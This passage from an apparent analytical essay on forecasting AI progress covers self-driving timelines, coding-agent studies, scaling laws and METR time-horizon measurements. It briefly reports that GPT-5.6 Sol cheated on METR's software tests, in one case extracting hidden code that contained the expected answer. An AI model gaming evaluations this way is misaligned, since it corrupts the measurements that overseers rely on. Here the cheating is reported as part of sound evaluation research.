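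The explanation is weaker as a strict rule. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports energy savings of 9% and 13% at two buildings, although the system had to learn from recorded data without an exact simulator. Google's Gemini reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 mathematics Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check directly. AlphaFold succeeded without the practice that games allow. The three features therefore help predict where the methods from games will work, but AI systems can also succeed in other ways, mainly where people have already produced a large record to learn from.

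Companies can pay for some of the features that games have and real-world tasks often lack, by hiring programmers to write tests, experts to grade answers and engineers to build simulators. This is a reason to expect more from larger budgets than the game victories alone would suggest. The self-driving car industry has tried this approach hardest, and its results show how far the approach got.

### What companies promised about self-driving cars

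Self-driving vehicles took the largest share of start-up funding in the AI Index's 2019 breakdown, $7.7 billion, before almost anyone could pay for a ride without a driver. Established companies were also spending heavily. Their leaders gave dates:

| Date | Promise or goal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, wanted his 11-year-old son not to need a driving licence in four and a half years | Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020 |
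| December 2015 | Elon Musk expected Tesla to have complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |
| August 2016 | Ford planned driverless ride-hailing cars for 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022 |
| September 2016 | Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected self-driving cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft agreed to sell its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary in April 2021 |
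| November 2017 | General Motors planned a large-scale city service for 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding them in December 2024 |
| March 2018 | Waymo planned up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo provided about 71,000 paid trips a day in March 2026 |

The people who made these promises were competing for investors, engineers and customers, so their dates were probably earlier than a neutral forecaster would have chosen. Some of them also knew the dates were unreliable. Urmson was largely right in March 2016 when he told an audience that the technology might take three years or thirty, and that both were partly true because it would arrive in some places much sooner than in others.

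By late 2026, paid driverless rides were an ordinary service in a limited number of places. Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* reports that Waymo grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* gives a figure of 250,000 for April 2025. Ridership therefore grew fivefold in the first eleven months and only doubled in the next eleven.

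Waymo (2026) forecast in February that it would pass a million rides a week by the end of the year. In early December, Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) still put the weekly total at more than 500,000. That figure may be out of date, but Waymo had not announced reaching its target. The article was about Waymo letting teenagers in six more cities ride alone, so what Urmson hoped for his son has begun to happen for younger children.

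The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) counts 15 US cities with Waymo service. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) cites 13 operating areas, probably because it groups some cities together. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go had completed more than 23 million orders by November, according to IT之家's *百度李彦宏：无人驾驶出租车安全记录大约是人类司机的 10 倍* (2026). Baidu says it is present in 28 cities worldwide, but that includes cities where it is only testing.

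These are still small numbers for the transport industry. Uber reported 3.5 billion trips, including deliveries, in the third quarter of 2025, or about 270 million a week. Waymo's half a million is about 0.2% of that.

The service is also expensive to build. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion in October. The February round was twice what all self-driving start-ups raised in the AI Index's 22-month count. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

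### What the delay was made of

In October 2015, Waymo's predecessor gave a blind man, Steve Mahan, a ride through Austin in a car with no steering wheel or pedals and no one else inside. Waymo took five years from that ride to open a service to the public in one area, and more than ten to reach half a million rides a week. Several problems caused the delay.

Driving needs a far lower failure rate than a demonstration can show. A robotaxi that completes 9,999 of every 10,000 five-mile trips fails about once every 50,000 miles. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This implies human drivers would have had about 1,030, or one every 260,000 miles. If each failed trip injured someone, the robotaxi would be about five times as dangerous as a human driver.

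The remaining failures tend to come from situations that are each rare and so hard to learn from. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a Waymo driving model on 30 million examples of human driving, about as many as AlphaGo had of human moves. They found that imitation wasn't enough and had to add artificial examples of cars drifting off course and colliding. AlphaGo could improve further through self-play, but a car can't safely practise that way on a public road, and a simulator helps only if its pedestrians and drivers behave like real ones.

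A lack of simulated practice doesn't seem to have held self-driving cars back. TechCrunch reported in July 2019 that Waymo had driven 10 billion miles in simulation, hundreds of times its distance on real roads. Companies are still trying to make simulation more realistic. The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* describes a new Baidu system that can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, about as much as one car covers in three years of testing. Its simulated road users make their own decisions and react to the robotaxi, which was the weakest area of older simulators.

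Proving that a car is safe takes time even after it has become safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it caused fewer deaths than human drivers. If people cause *r* deaths per mile and the fleet causes none in *n* miles, 95% confidence requires:

*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r*

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it, and any death would increase the distance. Waymo's total reached 270 million miles only in June 2026. Waymo can show a lower injury rate much sooner because injuries are more common than deaths, but it did the analysis itself and covered only five metropolitan areas.

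Some companies also lost permission or support to continue because of accidents. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber gave up its self-driving unit in December 2020. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

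Regulators can still reverse some of this progress. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after three of them drove into a construction zone. Similar incidents had happened in May. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it stopped its freeway rides in every market. Dnistran, in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*, notes that rides on city streets continued.

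Three cars made the same mistake, which rarely happens with human drivers because they make errors more or less independently. Every car in a fleet runs similar software, so a fleet can have a low average crash rate and still share a fault. Regulators therefore have reason to treat repeated errors more seriously than the average crash rate alone would justify. The ban is also costly for the business. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that airport trips are a huge part of the value these services could offer, and that those trips depend on freeways.

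Some of the delay comes from building the service one city at a time, because Waymo needs permits, depots, charging points and tests in each new place. The company is preparing for Toronto but expects its first riders there in 2028. The Los Angeles Times reports that officials in San Diego objected to Waymo's arrival and asked the state for more control over where the cars can go.

More money could speed up parts of this process by paying for depots and for testing more cars at once. It could help much less with rare situations that nobody had anticipated, or with the public's reaction to a video of a bad accident. Argo AI and Cruise closed despite having rich owners, but Waymo survived largely because Alphabet kept funding it through more than a decade of losses.

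### Language-model agents at work

Software companies can adopt AI much faster than taxi companies, because they need no vehicles or permits and can test most code before anyone relies on it. Since 2025, many programmers have used *agents*, language-model systems that carry out a task in many steps, which can include finding a bug, changing several files and running the tests. The best evidence on their effects comes from studies of different stages of the work.

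The cleanest large experiments tested an earlier kind of tool, which only suggested the next few lines of code. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues (2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company that randomly assigned access among 4,867 developers. Developers with access completed about 26% more tasks. Because access was random, the tool probably caused the increase, but the estimate is imprecise, and more completed tasks may not mean more useful products.

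METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, got the opposite result with more advanced tools. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025), METR asked 16 developers to work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards still thought they had been 20% faster.

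This experiment is too small and specialised to represent programming in general, and the tools have since improved. But it does show that when people are asked how much time AI saves them, they can be wrong even about whether it speeds them up or slows them down. METR ran a similar experiment with newer tools later in 2025 and found signs of a speed-up. However, randomised trials get harder to run as people come to depend on a technology, and many developers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the experiment would have underestimated the benefit.

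Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

A simple model shows that these figures don't have to conflict. If coding takes up a share *s* of the work behind a release and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by:

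1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

A 180% rise in activity means that *k* is 2.8. If coding was 36% of the work, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.3, which matches the 30% rise in releases. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and deal with problems. This calculation treats more activity as faster work, a generous assumption because some of the extra code may be unnecessary.

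The figures can't show how much the extra software is worth. A release can be a minor fix or a new product, and a useful program may take years to gain users. People's limited time and attention also restrict downloads, so downloads might not rise much even if every program got better.

Studies inside one company can link AI use to a developer's work in more detail. A study by He and co-authors followed 802 developers at a single firm. Following the same people over time avoids some problems of comparing keen users with reluctant ones, but a firm may reorganise its teams or change its targets during the study. A result from one employer may also depend on its code, managers and rules for using AI.

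The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that did was 3.7% in September 2023 and 5.4% in February 2024, but at that time the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods and services. It later asked about any business function, which immediately raised the measured share, so the earlier and later figures aren't comparable. On the newer question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to summer 2026.

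The survey is far more representative than a study of programmers, but its answers are only yes or no. A shop that used a chatbot to write one advertisement counts the same as a company that reorganised its customer service around AI. Most of the businesses counted are small, so the share of workers who use AI could be much higher than the share of businesses that do. The survey also can't show whether AI made any of these businesses more productive.

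Together, the studies suggest that language models spread quickly through individual tasks but more slowly through whole organisations. Writing code has most of the features that made games easy for AI to learn, since a computer can run and test code at little cost, while choosing a product that people want has almost none of them.

### The lag between a demonstration and regular use

The lag between a technical success and real-world use varies too much for one number to be useful. AlphaFold 2 won a protein-prediction contest in November 2020, and DeepMind opened a public database of its predictions eight months later. Hassabis says more than 3 million researchers now use it. Data-centre cooling went from a successful trial to automatic control in about two years. Driverless taxis took five years to reach a small public service, and OpenAI's robot hand was never used outside the laboratory.

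Much of this difference comes from how much harm a mistake can do before someone corrects it. A biologist can check an important AlphaFold prediction in the laboratory, and a programmer can reject a bad piece of code, but a passenger can't correct a driverless taxi in time. AlphaFold's quick spread is also only the start of a longer process. Looking up a protein's shape may save a drug researcher months, but the drug still has to go through years of trials, and code still has to become a product that someone uses.

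The date of a demonstration is therefore weak evidence about when real-world use will follow, unless it comes with a measured failure rate and an estimate of how low that rate has to go. Investment doesn't make the timing easier to forecast. Investors in self-driving start-ups were right that people would pay for driverless rides, but most of the companies that promised them by 2021 had left the business before such rides became common.

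## How capability has risen with compute

Deployed systems show when a capability reached ordinary use, but not how much each increase in compute contributed, because developers changed their methods, data and budgets at the same time. Scaling experiments are better controlled, because researchers train every model by the same method and vary only the amount of compute. Researchers usually measure a language model's error by its *loss*, a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next.

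### The power law

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss follows a power law:

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants fitted to the measurements. Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.05 for models of the best size for each compute budget. A tenfold rise in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11%. The next tenfold rise takes 11% off what remains, much like the earlier rule of one step per tenfold rise. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

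Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their model Chinchilla beat one four times its size that had used about the same compute. They also used a formula with a floor:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict every next word. With the published constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.94, of which E accounts for 1.69. Ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more text, would lower the loss to about 1.86. This would reduce the total loss by only 4%, but the part above E by 29%. Researchers can't observe E directly, so even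 a controlled experiment allows more than one defensible answer to how much a tenfold rise in compute achieves.

Both formulas describe pre-training, but compute now improves results at other stages too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that gains increasingly come from post-training, such as reinforcement learning, and from letting a model use more compute to write out intermediate steps before it answers. AlphaGo similarly gained from extra hardware during play. More pre-training still helps, but the curves from 2020 and 2022 don't measure how much a developer gains by spending on post-training or on compute used while answering.

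### From loss to test scores

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can lower it without getting better at any task that people care about. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines another problem, which arises with multiple-choice tests. The score depends on how the probability of the right answer compares with the probabilities of the few wrong answers offered. A larger model may assign the right answer a higher probability than a smaller model did and still fail, because it also assigns a higher probability to one of the wrong answers.

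Still, some scores do follow a simple curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments and tested the models on twelve popular benchmarks. They used this formula:

−log Q = A ÷ C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and A and α vary by benchmark. Suppose each tenfold rise in compute halves −log Q. A model that starts at 6% would then rise to 25%, 50%, 71%, 84% and 92%. The gain from each tenfold rise grows from 19 points to 25, then shrinks to 8, so a forecast based on only the first two gains would overestimate the later ones.

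Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their smaller models and used it to predict models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by nearly six on a test of school mathematics. This is a good result over a short range, since compute grows 6.7 times in a little over a year at the recent rate of four- to fivefold a year. OpenAI had extrapolated further before releasing GPT-4, using models with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often it would pass a set of programming problems. The average was predictable, but larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

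*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear pattern. Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend. One test of common sense gave a clean trend in one research group's setup and an irregular one in another's, partly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices.

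These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks, trained all their models in a consistent way, and fitted the curve only to models that scored at least five points above chance. Their method can therefore forecast progress on tasks that models have already begun to do, but not on tasks that they can't yet do at all. The argument from past progress is mostly about the second kind.

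Predicting a model's abilities from its loss works somewhat better than predicting them from compute. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models that trained on the same data and reached the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if their designs differ. But developers of the largest models keep changing their data, so the same-data condition rarely holds for long.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

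*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if small models perform no better than chance and models above some size do much better. Their examples included reasoning in several steps. If most valuable abilities emerged this way, forecasts based on past trends could be far too low or too high, since a long period without progress could come just before a large gain.

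Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. For example, a test might ask for a five-digit number and give credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time passes about 8% of the time. At 80% accuracy per digit, it passes 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77%. Steady gains in per-digit accuracy therefore produce a sharp rise in the score, whereas a test that gave credit for each digit would show the steady gains.

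This explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that predicting larger models' scores remains hard even with carefully chosen measures, and Lourie and colleagues cite tasks where the jump still appears under a different measure.

The reply is also more reassuring to forecasters than to people planning around the technology. An accountant needs all five digits to be right, so for them the system still becomes useful quickly. Partial credit can show that an ability is coming if someone measures the right part of it in advance.

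### What a given amount of compute can reach

The most extensive recent study asks how well the best models do for a given amount of compute, after developers have finished adapting them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. For each level of compute they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below, which leaves out a few freak results at the top. These scores follow an S-shaped curve:

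score = y₀ + R ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the compute used in initial training, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, R is the distance from y₀ to the ceiling, and a and b set where and how steeply the curve rises. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve gives 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a curve from one period still described the models of the next. It did on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Mathematics was the main exception, because its curve kept rising, mostly among models trained with the most compute. The best models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 3% on the mathematics test at the start of the record and 94% by the end. On a test that relies more on knowledge, models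 of that size rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

The mathematics result casts doubt on predicting future ability from a compute budget. The models were no larger than before, so much of the gain probably came from better methods and data, though developers may also have trained each model for longer. The steady results on the other four tests are also weaker evidence that compute predicts ability than they seem. Zhang and colleagues compared periods only over the range of compute that both covered, so they never used smaller models to predict larger ones. Also, a forecast that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curve.

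### Measuring the length of tasks

Test scores have a maximum of 100%, which makes long trends hard to draw. METR tried to avoid this by measuring ability in units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR finds it in four steps:

1. It collects software and research tasks that take people anywhere from one second to 16 hours.
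2. It times skilled people on them.
3. It runs each model on each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes.
4. It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each task length, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve has the form P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k), where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

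Most of the figures below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The GPT-4 and Mythos figures come from METR.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

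From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled at least eight times in three years, or about once every four and a half months. METR's original paper found a doubling every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, after re-estimating 14 models on a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) reported doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The starting date matters a great deal, because the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days and 17-fold if it doubles every 89. METR corrected its method that March, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the fastest of these rates was probably a little too high.

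A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that someone depends on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two figures give a k of about 0.6. If the curve kept its shape, the model's 95% horizon would be roughly two minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's graph has no data at such high success rates, and this calculation suggests that the omission is important.

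### Why METR distrusts its longest horizons

To place a model on the curve, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, but the best models can now do nearly all of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, so one more success or failure can change the estimate a lot. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been real or a statistical artefact.

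METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and cheating made the result even harder to interpret than the previous one. It detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treats cheating attempts, and METR doesn't consider any of these values reliable.

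On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements using much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at work that takes judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

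This fits an older complaint about the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a computer scores all of them, that none involves working with or against anyone else, and that mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. METR acknowledged in its original paper that the tasks differ from real work. These differences don't invalidate the trend, but they limit it to the kind of task where reinforcement learning works best.

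Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI systems. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This evidence is useful because nobody designed those tasks to be easy to score. But it covers only a few months, and employees may hand over messier work as the systems improve, which would hide some of the progress.

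### Epoch AI's index and the hardest mathematics test

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses all the scores together to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared if other models were tested on both. The best score on the index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

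In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Growth in training compute can't explain the speedup, because between GPT-4 and Grok 4 it stayed close to its earlier rate of a little over fourfold a year. The most likely cause is the methods for training models to reason, which developers adopted over the same period.

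The sharpest rise came on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems. But errors can't account for much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model at launch would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

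The test could have been useful for forecasting for at most fourteen months. In July 2025 there was only one score, so there was no trend to extend, and the last score leaves no room on the scale for further gains.

### How much of the rise came from spending

These trends combine the effects of bigger budgets, better chips and better methods, because none of them holds the method fixed. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate each effect in *From AGI to ASI*. Spending on computing hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and the compute available per dollar grew about 1.5-fold. They put the growth in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year based on older studies, and about sixfold based on a newer study that compares models across many benchmarks.

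Some estimates are much higher, up to 60× a year in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). That figure covers only catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers learn to match an existing model with less compute. They may do that by training a small model on a large one's answers, which can't produce an ability that no model has yet.

The three factors multiply to give the yearly growth in effective compute. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each factor's share of the sum is a reasonable measure of its contribution. If methods improve threefold a year, for example, spending's share is log 2.5 ÷ (log 2.5 + log 1.5 + log 3), or 38%.

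| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from spending | Share from better chips | Share from better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11-fold | 38% | 17% | 45% |
| 6-fold | 23-fold | 29% | 13% | 58% |
| 60-fold | 225-fold | 17% | 7% | 76% |

Compute, which combines spending and better chips, therefore accounts for between about a quarter and just over half of the growth. The gain to expect from new spending depends on that share. Suppose that Epoch AI's index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that this explains all of its 15-point annual rise. A thirtyfold increase in spending, roughly what Roser describes, would then add about 21 points if methods improve threefold a year, but only about 9 if they improve 60-fold. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra is smaller than the first figure and about twice the second.

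The shares probably understate the effect of spending, however. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and larger budgets pay for more experiments. The work on the origin of algorithmic progress also found that some methods help only at large scale, so part of their benefit is due to compute. If spending stopped growing, the gains from better methods might slow too.

The newest evidence on causes comes from METR's study of Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR had access to the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this acceleration.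 It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's researchers using AI in their own work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated this share at about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty.

Outsiders can't check this result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Infobae also reports METR's warnings that the index favours easily checked tasks and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts the acceleration but concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace.

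If METR is right, capability can improve faster even if training compute does not grow faster. Investment would still matter, though less directly, because the AI systems that help with AI research also run on computers that cost money.

### What the scores can't show

A trend in test scores can end because the test has no harder questions. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast the scores of much later models, because tests hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet. Models can also score well long before they are useful. By 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still no help with most tasks.

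Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even measures without a ceiling lack an agreed unit of capability. GPT-5's time horizon was about 50 times GPT-4's, and its score on Epoch AI's index was 24 points higher. Both figures show that GPT-5 was the better model, but they don't measure how much more it could do for people.

Whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down can depend on the units used to measure it. If the task horizon of AI models doubles at regular intervals, its growth accelerates when measured in hours but is steady when measured in doublings. The horizon's value to a user may follow neither pattern. Someone whose jobs each take ten minutes got most of the benefit once models could do ten-minute jobs reliably, and further doublings add little. Someone with a three-week project that can't be divided gains almost nothing as the horizon grows from one hour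 to twelve, but may gain a great deal from a single doubling much later.

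## Models that turn future spending into future capability

Time horizons and test scores show how fast AI systems improved while budgets were growing. Forecasters also need to estimate what would happen if budgets grew faster or stopped growing. Economists have studied this question in other industries for decades, and most models of AI progress use their equation for research.

### Why steady progress needs growing effort

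With the symbols AI researchers use, the equation is:

dA/dt = θ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, E is research effort and θ is a constant. Effort can mean researchers, compute for experiments, or both. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the rate of improvement, and if it is lower, teams waste some effort duplicating each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is zero, constant effort produces constant percentage growth, and if it is above zero, that growth slows over time.

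When effort grows steadily, efficiency settles into steady growth as well:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so a threefold rise counts half as much as a ninefold rise. The formula no longer includes the level of effort, so a research field of any size will eventually slow down if it stays that size, but not if it keeps multiplying.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examined several industries, products and firms, and found in every case that research effort was rising while research productivity, the percentage growth that each researcher produced, was falling. In its best-known case, Moore's law, keeping up the two-year doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to staff, a team of the original size would now need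 about 36 years for each doubling. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in productivity at about 6.8% a year, which compounds to a factor of 18 in about 41 years.

Research can be a good investment even when its productivity is falling. Doubling every two years for 41 years makes chips about 1.5 million times as dense, so in logarithmic terms density grew almost five times as fast as the number of researchers. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* also objects to treating constant exponential growth as the normal case. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is a far larger step than going from one to two, so it's not surprising that it takes more people. In absolute terms, each researcher now adds much more density than before. This objection is hard to settle for AI because there is no agreement on whether percentage or absolute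 gains in capability matter to users.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that λ ÷ β is about 1 for AI, since efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. If research inputs rose thirtyfold and stayed there, efficiency would eventually be about thirty times what it would otherwise have been. This one-time gain equals about three years of progress at the recent rate.

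Roser's premise that more resources bring more progress is compatible with this, but it supports less than it seems to. Progress may have kept its usual pace only because resources grew as he describes. If so, the past trend already includes the effect of rising investment, and a forecaster who extends the trend and then adds something extra for investment counts that effect twice. Karnofsky's worry that researchers ignore the field's growth applies only if resources are growing faster than they used to.

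### A model of time horizons and compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the research equation to connect METR's time horizon to the compute that developers buy. Their argument has four steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute.
2. A improves according to the research equation, and the only research effort that matters is experimental compute, the compute that developers use to try out ideas.
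3. Training compute and experimental compute each stay a fixed share of a developer's total research compute, so all three grow at the same rate.
4. Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given the other steps, this is possible only if a given percentage rise in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage.

The result is:

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute

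Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises 1%. Everything before the last term is constant, so halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and his co-authors put γ at about 0.45, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With those values, ten times the research compute makes the horizon about 7.7 times as long. A training run ten times as large would account for a factor of only 2.8, and better methods for the rest. If a developer's research compute rose thirtyfold, the horizon would become about twenty times as long, which is a little over four doublings. Roser's argument lacks a conversion rate of this kind. The estimate of 0.95 is only a rough fit here, because it comes from a version of the research equation that also includes researchers.

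The assumption that experimental compute is the only research input is the easiest to dispute. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model and leave their growth unchanged, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown much more slowly than its compute. But the main model leaves out AI systems that do research themselves. If these systems can find better methods without more experiments, horizon growth is no longer proportional to compute growth.

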